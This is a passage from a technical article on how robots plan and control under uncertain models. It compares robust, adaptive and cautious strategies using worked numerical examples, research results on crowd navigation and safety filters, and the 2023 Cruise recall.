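With the narrow range, the choice of controller hardly matters. With the wide range, the robust controller's cost is 24 percent higher than the certainty-equivalent controller's if the estimate is right, and more than double if $a$ is 0.4. But if $a$ is 1.6, the robust controller avoids the certainty-equivalent controller's cost of 38.7. If $a$ were 1.7, the certainty-equivalent controller would make the state grow by 8 percent per step, while the robust one would still be stable.

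According to Mania and colleagues, Dean and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiments. Certainty equivalence did better with accurate estimates but needed much smaller errors to keep the system stable. Dean and colleagues also tried two robust designs, one that limited the loss of performance and one that guaranteed only stability. The second did better when errors were small, because its constraint then ruled nothing out and it produced the certainty-equivalent controller.

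The two formulas are upper limits and can be far above the real losses. For the example with $a = 1$, the theorem of Mania and colleagues applies only to errors below about 0.0009, while Dean's applies up to about 0.076. With the constants included, the squared limit is the lower of the two only for errors below about 0.00003. But the certainty-equivalent controller loses only about 1 percent at an error of 0.1, which is more than a hundred times the largest error the theorem of Mania and colleagues covers. Mania and colleagues preferred simple formulas to tight ones, so the comparison is better evidence of how losses grow than of where to switch from one method to the other.

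### The price of robustness

*The Price of Robustness*, a 2004 paper on optimisation problems by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, limits how much can go wrong at once, as the "lightning does not strike twice" model does. The planner chooses how many uncertain quantities may take their worst values together and keeps the rest at their estimates. Choosing zero means trusting the estimates completely, and choosing the maximum means planning for the full worst case. The price in the title is how much worse the plan at each setting would do, if the estimates were correct, than a plan that trusts them completely.

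Suppose a robot has 100 minutes for deliveries. Each delivery should take 4 minutes, but any of them could take 5. If the robot wants to finish on time even with $\Gamma$ slow deliveries, it can plan $n$ deliveries as long as

$$4n + \Gamma \le 100.$$

The table shows the choices, supposing that each delivery has an independent 10 percent chance of being slow.

| Planned deliveries | Slow deliveries it can absorb | Price | Chance of running late |
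|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0% | 93% |
| 24 | 4 | 4% | 9% |
| 23 | 8 | 8% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 20 (all) | 20% | 0% |

Giving up two deliveries removes almost all the risk. Planning for the full worst case means giving up three more deliveries to guard against an event that would happen about once in 4,500 shifts.

This calculation assumes that delays are independent. If a crowded lift slows every delivery on one shift in ten, the robot will be late on those shifts whether it plans 23 deliveries or 25. Only planning 20 would keep it on time. A designer who knows that delays share a cause should include that cause in the model, because treating the delays as independent makes planning 23 deliveries look safer than it is.

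Planners that search ahead from the current state can similarly look for the worst case only among transitions relevant to the current decision, as Rostov and Kaisers do in *Robust Online Planning with Imperfect Models*. They compare this with limiting the number of quantities that may be wrong. The designer also sets an error bound for each transition.

The loss from planning conservatively doesn't always grow smoothly with the error bound. In the job example, the robot estimates a 60 percent chance of success. If it allows for an error of up to 10 percentage points, the job is still worth at least 5, so the robot takes it and loses nothing by being cautious. Just above 10 points, it switches to the sure reward and loses an average of 1 per choice if its estimate is right. Widening the range further doesn't change its choice or the loss. A small change to the uncertainty set can therefore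 have a large effect near the point where the robot switches and none elsewhere. The set may also include combinations that can't occur, as with the rectangular set that kept the drone at its depot.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

Once a crowd passes a certain level of complexity, a cautious robot's planner rates every way forward as unsafe. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem.

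Part of the problem is that predictions become less certain further into the future. Suppose a pedestrian will reach the robot in 5 seconds, and the planner's estimate of their sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. The 95 percent range for the person's position is then almost 6 metres wide. In a corridor 5 metres wide, one person is enough to block every path. A second before they meet, the range is only 1.2 metres wide, but by then the robot may have stopped or swerved.

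Many researchers therefore tried to predict individual pedestrians more precisely, or kept the predicted uncertainty artificially small because the robot would soon replan. Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that these approaches only help in sparse crowds. Suppose the robot knows everyone's path exactly but assumes that it can't influence those paths. In a fixed area, each extra person then leaves the robot less room, so its best route can only get worse. For example, four people, each half a metre wide, could walk abreast down a corridor 3 metres wide, with gaps of 20 centimetres between them and beside the walls. A robot half a metre wide couldn't get through, however good its predictions were, even though the people could free up to a metre of space by moving closer together.

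People usually do make room for each other. Trautman adds this to the model by predicting the paths of the robot and the pedestrians together. The model starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair at each moment,

$$1 - \alpha\, e^{-d^2/(2h^2)},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets the size of the safety margin and $\alpha$ its strength. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the factor is 0.01 if they collide, 0.40 at a distance of $h$ and 0.99 at a distance of $3h$. Combinations in which people and robot bend their paths around each other keep most of their probability. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, and repeats the calculation with new observations.

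Trautman rejects a simpler model, in which everyone gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The joint model predicts some cooperation, but if a person keeps walking straight at the robot, the observations come to outweigh that prediction and the robot goes around them.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they recorded 488 runs in which a robot had to cross 6 metres of busy floor. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the researchers counted those runs as unsafe.

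The planner that predicted each person separately had more of its runs in dense crowds, which makes its overall rate look worse. The last column of the table adjusts for this by applying each planner's rate at each crowd density to the mix of crowds that the separate-prediction planner faced.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% | 63% |
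| Models people making way | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Also models where people are heading | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Modelling cooperation still helped after the adjustment, but the best planner was about twice as safe rather than three times as safe. The adjusted figures are rough because some densities had only a few runs. The operator beside the robot probably also affected how people moved.

The planner that ignored cooperation was often unsafe because it kept the robot away from people. It found no path through the crowd, so it moved the robot slowly along the walls, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. A fourth planner drove straight ahead and slowed down whenever a collision looked possible. It was always safe by design, but when the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre, it stopped until people left. Human operators steering the robot remotely completed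 85 runs safely, including in dense crowds, so there was a safe path in most of these situations.

Stopping can also make the problem worse. Trautman and colleagues point out that people have trouble interpreting a motionless robot, which might be waiting for them or switched off. Their cooperative robot turned in place while it looked for a gap, which showed people that it was trying to get past.

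The cooperative model assumes that people notice the robot, but cafeteria visitors hardly noticed the first version, a low platform with a camera and a laptop. Trautman and colleagues had to give it roughly the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Even then, the cooperative planners usually failed at densities above about 0.8 people per square metre. Later work has tried to learn the interactions instead of specifying them by hand. Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017), in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, criticise hand-written rules based on distance for failing to generalise to complex crowds, and model everyone's future paths jointly.

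### When the cautious action is wrong

Many systems have a *fallback*, a default action such as stopping, for when their plan seems unreliable. Whether a fallback is safe depends on the situation, so choosing one also requires a model.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. The driverless car steered right and braked hard but still hit the person. According to a recall document from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the driverless car's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged the person forward.

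Pulling over after a minor side impact makes sense because it clears the way for other traffic. The software's response assumed that nobody was in front of the car or underneath it. Cruise acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* that pulling over when the car should stay still could increase the risk of injury. The company paused its driverless fleet on 26 October and filed the recall on 7 November. According to NHTSA, the recall covered 950 vehicles and included the case of a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise said it had developed a software fix and installed it on its supervised test fleet, according to Autonomous Vehicle International.

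The most likely explanation of a crash can be a poor basis for choosing a fallback. Suppose staying in the lane has an expected harm of 1, because another car might hit the stationary one. Pulling over has a harm of 0 if the road is clear and 1,000 if someone is under the car, so it is the better choice only if the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 1,000. A system that is 99 percent sure of a side impact should therefore stay in the lane if the remaining 1 percent is the chance that a person is under the car.

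Stopping can also cause harm. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stalled traffic. Drivers can usually go around one stationary car, but a power cut can affect every car in an area at once. Designers who judge whether stopping is safe by considering each car separately assume that the rest of the traffic keeps moving. If a hundred cars are each stopped 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, about one will be stationary at any moment. If a shared cause stops them all together 1 percent of the time, the average is the same, but all hundred block the streets at once.

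Worst-case planning doesn't remove this difficulty, because every action can have a bad worst case. After a crash, a car that stays in its lane might be hit by a lorry, and one that pulls over might drag someone. Choosing between them requires knowing which outcome is plausible after that particular crash. Wang's robot had the same problem on a smaller scale, hitting more obstacles when it steered away from uncertain predictions.

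### Caution that prevents learning

A planner that avoids unfamiliar actions also gathers no data about them. In the job example, the robot has seen 24 successes in 40 tries, so the chance of success could plausibly be as low as 45 percent. After another 53 tries with the same success rate, that lower bound would rise above 50 percent and the robust planner would accept the job. But the planner takes the sure reward each time, so after a thousand more choices it still has only the same 40 results. If its estimate was right, it has lost about 1,000 in reward.

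The robot would have given up little reward to find out. Even if the true chance of success were 45 percent, the 53 tries would earn it only about 27 less than the sure reward would. It would then probably return to the sure reward, with better evidence for that choice. A robust planner that considers only its current model assigns no value to this information, however many choices lie ahead.

CMAX has the same problem, because it never removes a mark. A planner that penalizes scarce data keeps reducing its uncertainty about its familiar route, but not about the alternatives. Certainty-equivalent planners can get stuck too, like the caterpillar that never checks the bush. But in the job example, the certainty-equivalent robot tries the job because its estimate favours doing so, and it therefore keeps collecting the data that would correct that estimate.

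In linear control, researchers can calculate how learning and caution interact. If an adaptive controller adds random probes with a variance of $\sigma^2$ to its actions, the error in the model after $T$ steps is proportional to $1/(\sigma\sqrt{T})$. The controller's total extra cost, leaving out constants, is then at most about

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + T\sigma^2 \;\text{(certainty-equivalent)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma} + T\sigma^2 \;\text{(robust)}.$$

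The first term in each formula comes from planning with an inaccurate model, and the second comes from the probes. The first terms differ because one guarantee grows with the square of the model's error and the other with the error itself.

Mania and colleagues explain that the certainty-equivalent controller balances the two terms with a probe variance of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which limits its extra cost over $T$ steps to about $\sqrt{T}$. The robust controller needs a variance of about $T^{-1/3}$, which limits its extra cost to about $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, these limits are on the order of 1,000 and 10,000, and the robust controller's probes have ten times the variance. So under these guarantees, a controller that is cautious about its model has to disturb the system more to learn. If safety rules keep its probes small, it learns more slowly and has to plan for a wide range of models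 for longer.

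## Combining the strategies and choosing among them

A robust controller plans for a wide range of models. If it drops models as its data rule them out, it can start out cautious and become less so as it learns. A system can also be cautious about safety but not performance, or in training but not in the real world.

### Shrinking the uncertainty set

Robust adaptive model predictive control combines tubes with a method called *set-membership identification*. The dynamics depend on unknown parameters $\theta$,

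$$x_{t+1} = A(\theta)x_t + B(\theta)u_t + w_t,$$

and the designer knows only that the disturbance $w_t$ lies in some limited set $W$. After each step, the controller discards every $\theta$ that couldn't have produced its measurements. *Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (2020) defines the values that are consistent with the last $s$ steps as

$$\Delta_k = \left\{\theta : x_{t+1} - A(\theta)x_t - B(\theta)u_t \in W \text{ for } t = k-s, \dots, k-1\right\}.$$

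Ideally, the new uncertainty set is the overlap between $\Delta_k$ and the old one.

In the earlier tube example, a robot 0.5 m wide could be off by up to 0.15 m per step, so it couldn't plan a route through a 0.9 m doorway. Suppose this error has two causes. A command to move $u$ metres moves the robot $\theta u$ metres, where the grip $\theta$ is between 0.8 and 1.2, and bumps add or subtract up to 0.05 m. At the top speed of 0.5 m per step, the unknown grip accounts for up to 0.10 m of the error. The table shows what the controller learns from two moves.

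| Command | Distance moved | Values of $\theta$ that fit this move | Uncertainty set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| 0.5 m | 0.52 m | 0.94 to 1.14 | 0.94 to 1.14 |
| 0.5 m | 0.46 m | 0.82 to 1.02 | 0.94 to 1.02 |

If the controller now plans with $\theta = 0.98$, it is wrong about the grip by at most 0.04. The largest error per step falls to $0.04 \times 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.07$ m. The feedback still halves the deviation at each step, so the robot can stray at most 0.14 m from its path instead of 0.3 m. The robot now needs a gap of only 0.78 m, so the controller can plan a route through the doorway.

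The controller discards only impossible values of $\theta$, so the true value stays in the set at every step. *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation* (2022) takes this result from Lorenzen and colleagues. A plan that is safe for every model in the set remains safe after learning shrinks the set.

This depends on the disturbance staying within its assumed limit. Suppose the true $\theta$ is 1 and a bump holds the robot back by 0.06 m, slightly more than the designer allowed for. The robot moves 0.44 m, which is consistent with values from 0.78 to 0.98, so the set of possible values shrinks to 0.94 to 0.98. The set no longer contains the true value, but the controller gets no sign of the error. A forward bump of 0.10 m would leave no possible values, which would at least show that an assumption was wrong.

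The controller also needs to make informative moves. If the robot moves forward only 0.1 m at a time, the bumps could account for a range of $\theta$ values 1.0 wide, so a move of exactly 0.1 m would rule out nothing in the original set. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) cites an earlier proof that the set shrinks to the true value with probability 1 if the inputs are persistently exciting, the limit on the disturbance is tight, and the controller keeps the exact set. With many parameters, the exact set can become arbitrarily complicated, so controllers usually keep a simpler set that contains it. The paper proves that sets of fixed complexity also converge to the true value.

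*Robust adaptive model predictive control with persistent excitation conditions* (2022) points out that the controller can estimate the average disturbance as another unknown parameter, so a steady wind doesn't have to widen the tube forever. If the parameters change over time, the controller has to allow for that when it uses old data. In *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems* (2017), the controller works out which current parameter values are consistent with each past measurement and keeps those consistent with all of them. For example, if $\theta$ can change by up to 0.01 per step, a measurement from ten steps ago gives a range 0.1 wider at each end than when it was new.

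The same method can protect a robot from a learned policy that has no guarantee of its own. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) allows an action only if it leads to a state from which a backup controller can keep the robot safe. The backup controller only has to keep the robot safe, so it may perform poorly at the task. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) combines this check with a shrinking uncertainty set. It also uses earlier backup plans to enlarge the set of states that count as safe, so the system can intervene less often as it learns. The paper tests this approach on numerical examples with up to 16 state dimensions.

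### One model for safety and another for performance

A controller doesn't have to use the same model to check safety and to compare costs. Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, keep two models. One is a fixed linear model with a known limit on its error. The other adds a learned correction $\mathcal{O}$, which can come from any statistical method:

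$$\bar x_{t+1} = A\bar x_t + Bu_t \;\text{(fixed)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde x_{t+1} = A\tilde x_t + Bu_t + \mathcal{O}(\tilde x_t, u_t) \;\text{(learned)}.$$

At each step, the controller looks for the sequence of controls with the lowest cost according to the learned model. It considers only sequences for which the tube around the fixed model's predicted path stays within every safety limit. Then it applies the first control, updates the correction and repeats the search.

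Aswani and colleagues prove that if a safe plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step and the robot never breaks a limit. The proof doesn't depend on what the learned model predicts, so a correction trained on faulty data could make the robot slow or wasteful but couldn't make it hit a wall. If the data are varied enough, the controller's choices also converge to those of a controller that knows the true dynamics.

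Even if the learned model is usually more accurate, using it for the safety check as well could require a larger margin. Suppose the fixed model is off by at most 0.15 m and the correction can shift its prediction by up to 0.10 m. If the correction goes in the wrong direction, the learned model can be off by up to 0.25 m. Without further evidence about the correction, a guarantee has to allow for that error.

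The drawback is that the safety margin never shrinks, so a robot that starts out needing a gap of 1.1 m will always need that gap, however much it learns. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues make this criticism in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017). They add that a fixed safety model may also fail to keep the real system safe if the model's limits are wrong. Their framework updates the safety model too.

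One method starts from a worst-case game like the one in FaSTrack. The solution gives a safe region and a control that keeps the robot inside it. Any policy can control the robot inside the region, and the safe control takes over at the edge. A Gaussian process estimates the unmodelled forces at each state, and the game allows for a range around that estimate. As data accumulate, the range can narrow and the safe region can grow.

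Suppose a drone is descending at 2 metres per second and can slow down by 4 metres per second squared in still air. A downward push of $d$ reduces this to $4-d$, so the drone needs

$$\frac{2^2}{2(4-d)}$$

metres to stop. If $d$ could be as high as 2, the safe control has to take over 1 metre above the ground. If data show that $d$ is at most 0.5, it can wait until 0.57 metres. But if somebody then turns on a fan that pushes with $d = 3$, the drone needs 2 metres, and a system that waits until 0.57 metres will crash.

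Fisac and colleagues therefore also have the safe control take over when observations fall outside the range that the guarantee assumes, while there is still room to retreat. They demonstrated this check on a small quadrotor that learned to follow a vertical path near the ground. When they turned on a fan it had never encountered, the check made the drone retreat. Without the check, such a disturbance could cause a crash even under the safety policy. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of this type of safety analysis, reports that the drone withstood the disturbance with online learning and failed without it.

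This shows that the method can work on real hardware, but the safety analysis treated the drone as a simple point mass. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that both the game and the Gaussian process scale poorly to systems with many state variables. The check also has to detect the fan's airflow early enough, because a drone that first meets it at a height of 1 metre cannot stop in time.

### Updating where the model can be accurate

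As in the earlier example of misspecification, a robot that can adjust only its distance per move predicts its moves on dry floor less accurately if it also tries to fit a slip on ice. Suppose worn wheels have shortened its moves on dry floor from 1 cell to 0.9, and it records moves of 0.9, 0.9 and, on ice, 2 cells. Fitting all three gives 1.27 cells per move. Leaving out the slip gives 0.9, which is right everywhere except on ice. The robot can then mark the ice and avoid it.

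*Focused Adaptation of Dynamics Models for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Mitrano, LaGrassa and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach for a two-armed robot that has to place a rope under a car engine. The initial model comes from a simple simulation of a rope in free space. The real rope behaves differently from the simulated one even in free space, but the robot can learn that difference from fairly little data, whereas learning how the rope bends around obstacles takes much more.

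Their method, FOCUS, gives each recorded transition a weight that depends on the model's squared error $e$:

$$w = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\varphi_j\,(e - \gamma)\right)}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a threshold for the error (not a discount factor), and $\varphi_j$ increases with the training step $j$. With $\gamma = 0.08$ and $\varphi_j = 5j+3$, one of the paper's schedules, transitions with errors of 0.04 and 0.12 start with similar weights of 0.53 and 0.47. By step 20, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the transition with the larger error has little effect on the model's training.

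The system recalculates each transition's weight throughout training. As the model gets better at the easy transitions, its error on similar ones falls below the threshold, and their weights rise too. In the rope data, the share of transitions below the threshold rose from 52 to 80 percent over 20 rounds of training. The rest, mostly collisions, kept weights near zero. On held-out free-space motions, the resulting model had significantly lower errors than one trained on all the data equally or one trained with fixed transition weights.

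When a model ignores part of its data, the planner needs to avoid the situations that part covers. FOCUS therefore trains a model deviation estimator alongside the model, and the planner rejects moves with a high estimated error. The planner still accepts about 1 percent of these moves so that the robot can find out whether the estimator is too pessimistic.

In simulation, FOCUS needed less data than the alternatives for both the rope task and a plant-watering task. One alternative used the same kind of estimator but trained its model on all the data equally. It never found a path to the goal in the rope task because its model wasn't accurate enough anywhere, so the estimator ruled out too many moves. Updating a model and avoiding its unreliable parts therefore don't automatically work well together. In plant watering, where the easy and hard transitions differed less, both alternatives eventually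 did well.

On the real robot, FOCUS succeeded in 15 of 32 trials, compared with 11 of 32 for a conventional method that used all the data and no estimator. Chance could easily produce a difference this small, and Mitrano and colleagues trained each method only once, with one starting position and one goal. They suggest that errors in tracking the rope and moving the arms may have reduced the benefit.

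Like CMAX, FOCUS assumes that the robot can reach the goal without entering the regions it treats as unreliable. The robot must also start outside them. If the robot could place the rope only by bending it around a bracket, FOCUS would learn to ignore the data the robot needs most.

### Avoiding uncertainty in training, seeking it in the world

A system that avoids uncertain regions can't learn about them. To keep learning, it can limit its caution to imagined runs, where the model's errors can mislead the policy, and still visit uncertain regions in the real world, where it can collect data that helps correct those errors. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to systems that, like Dyna, alternate between collecting real data and training a policy in a learned model.

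Before each action, real or imagined, COPlanner draws several candidate actions from the current policy. It simulates a few steps after each one and adds up the predicted rewards $r$ and the ensemble's disagreement $u$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i r_i + \alpha \sum_i u_i.$$

In imagined runs, $\alpha$ is negative, so disagreement counts against an action. When the system acts in the real world, $\alpha$ is positive. The table uses made-up totals for three actions and values of $\alpha$ from one set of the paper's experiments.

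| Action | Predicted reward | Disagreement | Score in the model ($\alpha = -2$) | Score in the real world ($\alpha = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 1 | **8** | 11 |
| Uncertain but promising | 9 | 3 | 3 | **12** |
| Uncertain and unpromising | 2 | 4 | −6 | 6 |

The policy trains on the familiar action, while the real robot tries the promising one. The robot doesn't try the unpromising action, even though its result is the most uncertain. If the promising action works as predicted, disagreement about it falls and the policy can start to train on it too.

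Wang and colleagues added COPlanner to two existing methods and tested them on simulated robots. COPlanner raised the average final performance of MBPO, which works from joint positions and velocities, by 16.9 percent on one group of tasks and 32.8 percent on another. In one walking task, MBPO with COPlanner reached a given score after about 60,000 real steps instead of 100,000. COPlanner also improved the performance of DreamerV3, which worked from images, by 9.6 percent and more than halved the data it needed.

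Each strategy was tested alone on four tasks. Seeking uncertainty in the real world clearly improved results on all of them. Avoiding uncertainty in the model helped less, and on the image-based tasks it could slow early learning or prevent the system from finding a useful policy. Using both strategies worked best, but much of the benefit came from the better data collected by seeking uncertainty.

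All these robots were simulated, so falls did no damage. A real robot given a bonus for disagreement would go where its model is least reliable, so it would need a separate safety check, such as the one in Fisac and colleagues' framework, to limit which of those places it can explore.

A system can also be cautious in training but adapt once it is in use. *Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a conservative policy trained on a fixed dataset. While the policy runs, a planner updates its beliefs about the dynamics and improves on the policy's actions by averaging over several plausible models.

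### Overriding a policy in unfamiliar situations

A *safety filter* checks the actions of another policy or a human operator and replaces those that are too dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents one for robots that work from camera images, where engineers can't write down the dynamics or describe every kind of failure.

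Their filter uses a latent world model like Dreamer's. A classifier $\ell(z)$ is negative if the latent state $z$ is a failure, such as a collapsed tower of blocks. Leaving out a discount factor, the safety value of a state is

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\right\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state. An ordinary value adds up rewards, so a later success can make up for an earlier failure. Here the minimum keeps the worst moment of the whole run. If $V$ is negative, the robot can't avoid failure whatever it does next.

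This works only if the model predicts failures correctly. In one test, a simulated car had to avoid an area that no car had entered in the training data. When Seo and colleagues used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into that area, the predicted car jumped to a safe position elsewhere. A filter based on that prediction would have allowed the car to go in.

They therefore treat unfamiliar transitions as failures too. If $u$ is the ensemble's disagreement and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold, they replace $\ell(z)$ with

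$$\min\left\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\right\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. This is negative if the model either predicts a failure or disagrees too much about what will happen. They set $\varepsilon$ by conformal calibration on whole trajectories. The filter, called UNISafe, then applies these rules:

- If the proposed action leads to a state with a high enough safety value, the robot takes it.
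- Otherwise, the robot takes the fallback action that the filter considers safest.
- If the ensemble also disagrees too much about the fallback action, the robot stops and waits for a person.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of three while keeping the top one on the stack. The table shows results in percent over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time |
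|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 |
| Trained only on successful runs | 71 | 28 | 1 |
| Known and unfamiliar failures, simple variance | 54 | 18 | 28 |
| Known and unfamiliar failures, UNISafe's measure | 72 | 20 | 8 |

The two versions in the last rows differ in how they measure disagreement. UNISafe's measure separates the model's lack of knowledge from randomness in the world. The other version uses simple variance, which led to slightly fewer failures, but its filter intervened so much that the robot often ran out of time. A very cautious filter is safe partly because it keeps the robot from doing its task.

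The hardware test used a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a tower and places it on top. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 720 recorded runs, of which 90 ended in failure. They then replayed 50 sequences of actions that had knocked the tower over. The tower still fell in 82 percent of the replays with a filter that considered only known failures, compared with 8 percent with UNISafe.

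This difference is far too large to be chance, and the other filter had the advantage of a stricter safety margin. But every replayed sequence was dangerous, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interfere with good actions. In a demonstration, a human operator could play freely with the filter running, but this didn't include a measured success rate. The blocks were also in nearly the same arrangement every time. Seo and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for the whole system. Their calibration limits only how often the filter wrongly flags familiar transitions as unfamiliar.

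Seo and colleagues also compared filtering with an uncertainty penalty during training. In the block-pulling task, a policy trained offline with such a penalty failed 63 percent of the time, and adding UNISafe cut this to 26 percent. When they changed the size, weight and friction of the blocks, UNISafe cut the failure rate from 95 to 36 percent. They tried only one strength of penalty, so a stronger one might have done better.

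UNISafe uses uncertainty differently from the simulated robot that hit more obstacles when it avoided uncertain predictions, so these results don't necessarily conflict. UNISafe also learns from recorded failures, looks for a fallback before the robot reaches an uncertain region, and can stop. The arm can usually hold still without danger, while the simulated robot had moving obstacles around it.

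### Ten trips

An example shows how to choose between the basic strategies. Suppose a robot has to make ten trips, and its owner measures both travel time and damage in minutes. According to the model, route A takes 10 minutes. The model has a 20 percent chance of being wrong about A, in which case the first trip on it comes to $L$ minutes in total, including any damage. Route B takes 16 minutes at normal speed or 20 at a cautious speed.

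A robot that tries A and updates its model will keep using A if the first trip goes well. If not, it makes the other nine trips on B. A robot that avoids A uses B from the start, and a cautious one uses B at the slower speed.

| Strategy | A is as predicted (80%) | The model is wrong about A (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try A and update | 100 | $L + 144$ | $108.8 + 0.2L$ |
| Avoid A | 160 | 160 | 160 |
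| Caution throughout | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Trying A is best on average if $L$ is below 256. If the mistake only causes a 50-minute detour, the average is 118.8, well below 160. If it causes damage equivalent to 1,000 minutes, the average is 308.8, and even being cautious throughout has a lower average.

The limit of 256 depends on the number of trips. For $n$ trips, trying A is better than avoiding it if

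$$L < 24n + 16.$$

For a single trip, the robot should accept a possible loss of at most 40. For 100 trips, it should accept up to 2,416, because a successful test saves time on every later trip. This assumes the robot can continue after its mistake. If the mistake destroys the robot, $L$ has to include the cost of replacing it and the loss from any trips it can no longer make.

So far, caution throughout has no advantage over avoiding A, because B is safe at either speed. Suppose instead that B has an unmarked hazard with probability $r$. At normal speed, the first trip then costs 1,000, after which the robot drives cautiously. At the cautious speed, the hazard does no harm. If B has the hazard, a robot that avoids A now pays $1{,}000 + 9 \times 20 = 1{,}180$ instead of 160, so its average cost is

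$$160 + 1{,}020r.$$

Planning conservatively throughout is the better choice if $r$ is above about 3.9 percent. Even after flagging every transition there is reason to distrust, a robot may still need a safety margin because the model may be wrong about others.

The hazard adds much less to the average cost for a robot that tries A, about $203r$, because that robot uses B only if A fails. With $L = 100$ and $r = 10$ percent, the average cost is about 149 for trying A, 262 for avoiding A, and 200 for caution. So avoiding a doubtful route can be the worst of the three choices if the supposedly safe alternative is also uncertain.

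A strict worst-case planner would ignore these probabilities. If its uncertainty set includes both problems and $L$ is above 20, it chooses caution throughout, even if $r$ is only 0.1 percent. At that value of $r$, caution costs 200, while avoiding A costs about 161 on average.

A combination can do better than any of the three. Suppose the robot can make its first trip on A slowly, taking 15 minutes if the route is fine. If it isn't, the robot notices in time to turn back and reach its destination by B, for a total of 30 minutes. If B has no hazard, the average cost is

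$$0.8 \times (15 + 90) + 0.2 \times (30 + 144) = 118.8.$$

This is better than trying A at full speed whenever $L$ is above 50, and always better than avoiding A. The robot is cautious only on the route it needs to learn about, and only until it has the answer. Adaptive CMAX++ also changes strategy over repeated trips, but it compares two estimated costs instead of using probabilities.

### Criteria for choosing

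In most real tasks, nobody knows these probabilities and costs precisely. A few questions about the task can still narrow down the choice.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model class represent the true dynamics? | Update the model | Mark the errors, or fit the model only where it can be accurate |
| Is the error local? | Marking it costs little | Update the model, or plan for a range of models |
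| Is there a way round? | Avoid the error | Learn the real cost of the transition, or use another model for it |
| Can the robot recover from a first mistake? | Try the plan, then update or mark | Mark doubtful regions in advance, or keep a worst-case margin |
| Will the robot repeat the task often? | Spend time learning | Avoid what is doubtful if there is a way round |
| Does the world keep changing? | Keep updating, let old marks and data expire, and keep a margin | Old marks and data stay useful |

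The pattern of residuals can help answer the first two questions. But the question about a first mistake must be answered before the robot has any data from the task, so the answer has to come from a designer's knowledge or from tests elsewhere.

The answers can also point to different strategies for the same task. A model of a chemical reactor may have the right form and only a few unknown numbers, which favours updating, but one bad experiment could cause an explosion. In this case, the controller can start with a wide uncertainty set and shrink it using data from ordinary operation, while staying safe under every model that remains in the set. If a mistake would be irreversible, and the robot can neither avoid the unreliable parts of the model nor learn safely, none of the strategies makes the task safe, and the robot should leave it to a person.

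In a changing world, the robot has to decide when to recheck an old mark. On the icy grid, the detour to the charger takes five moves. Suppose the robot estimates a 50% chance that the ice in cell 3 has melted. The direct route takes three moves if the ice has melted. Otherwise, the robot slides to cell 5 and goes around through cells 10 and 9, for a total of six moves. The direct route takes 4.5 moves on average, so it is worth trying even if the robot will never make the trip again. If a slide could break the robot, it should keep the mark and take the detour.
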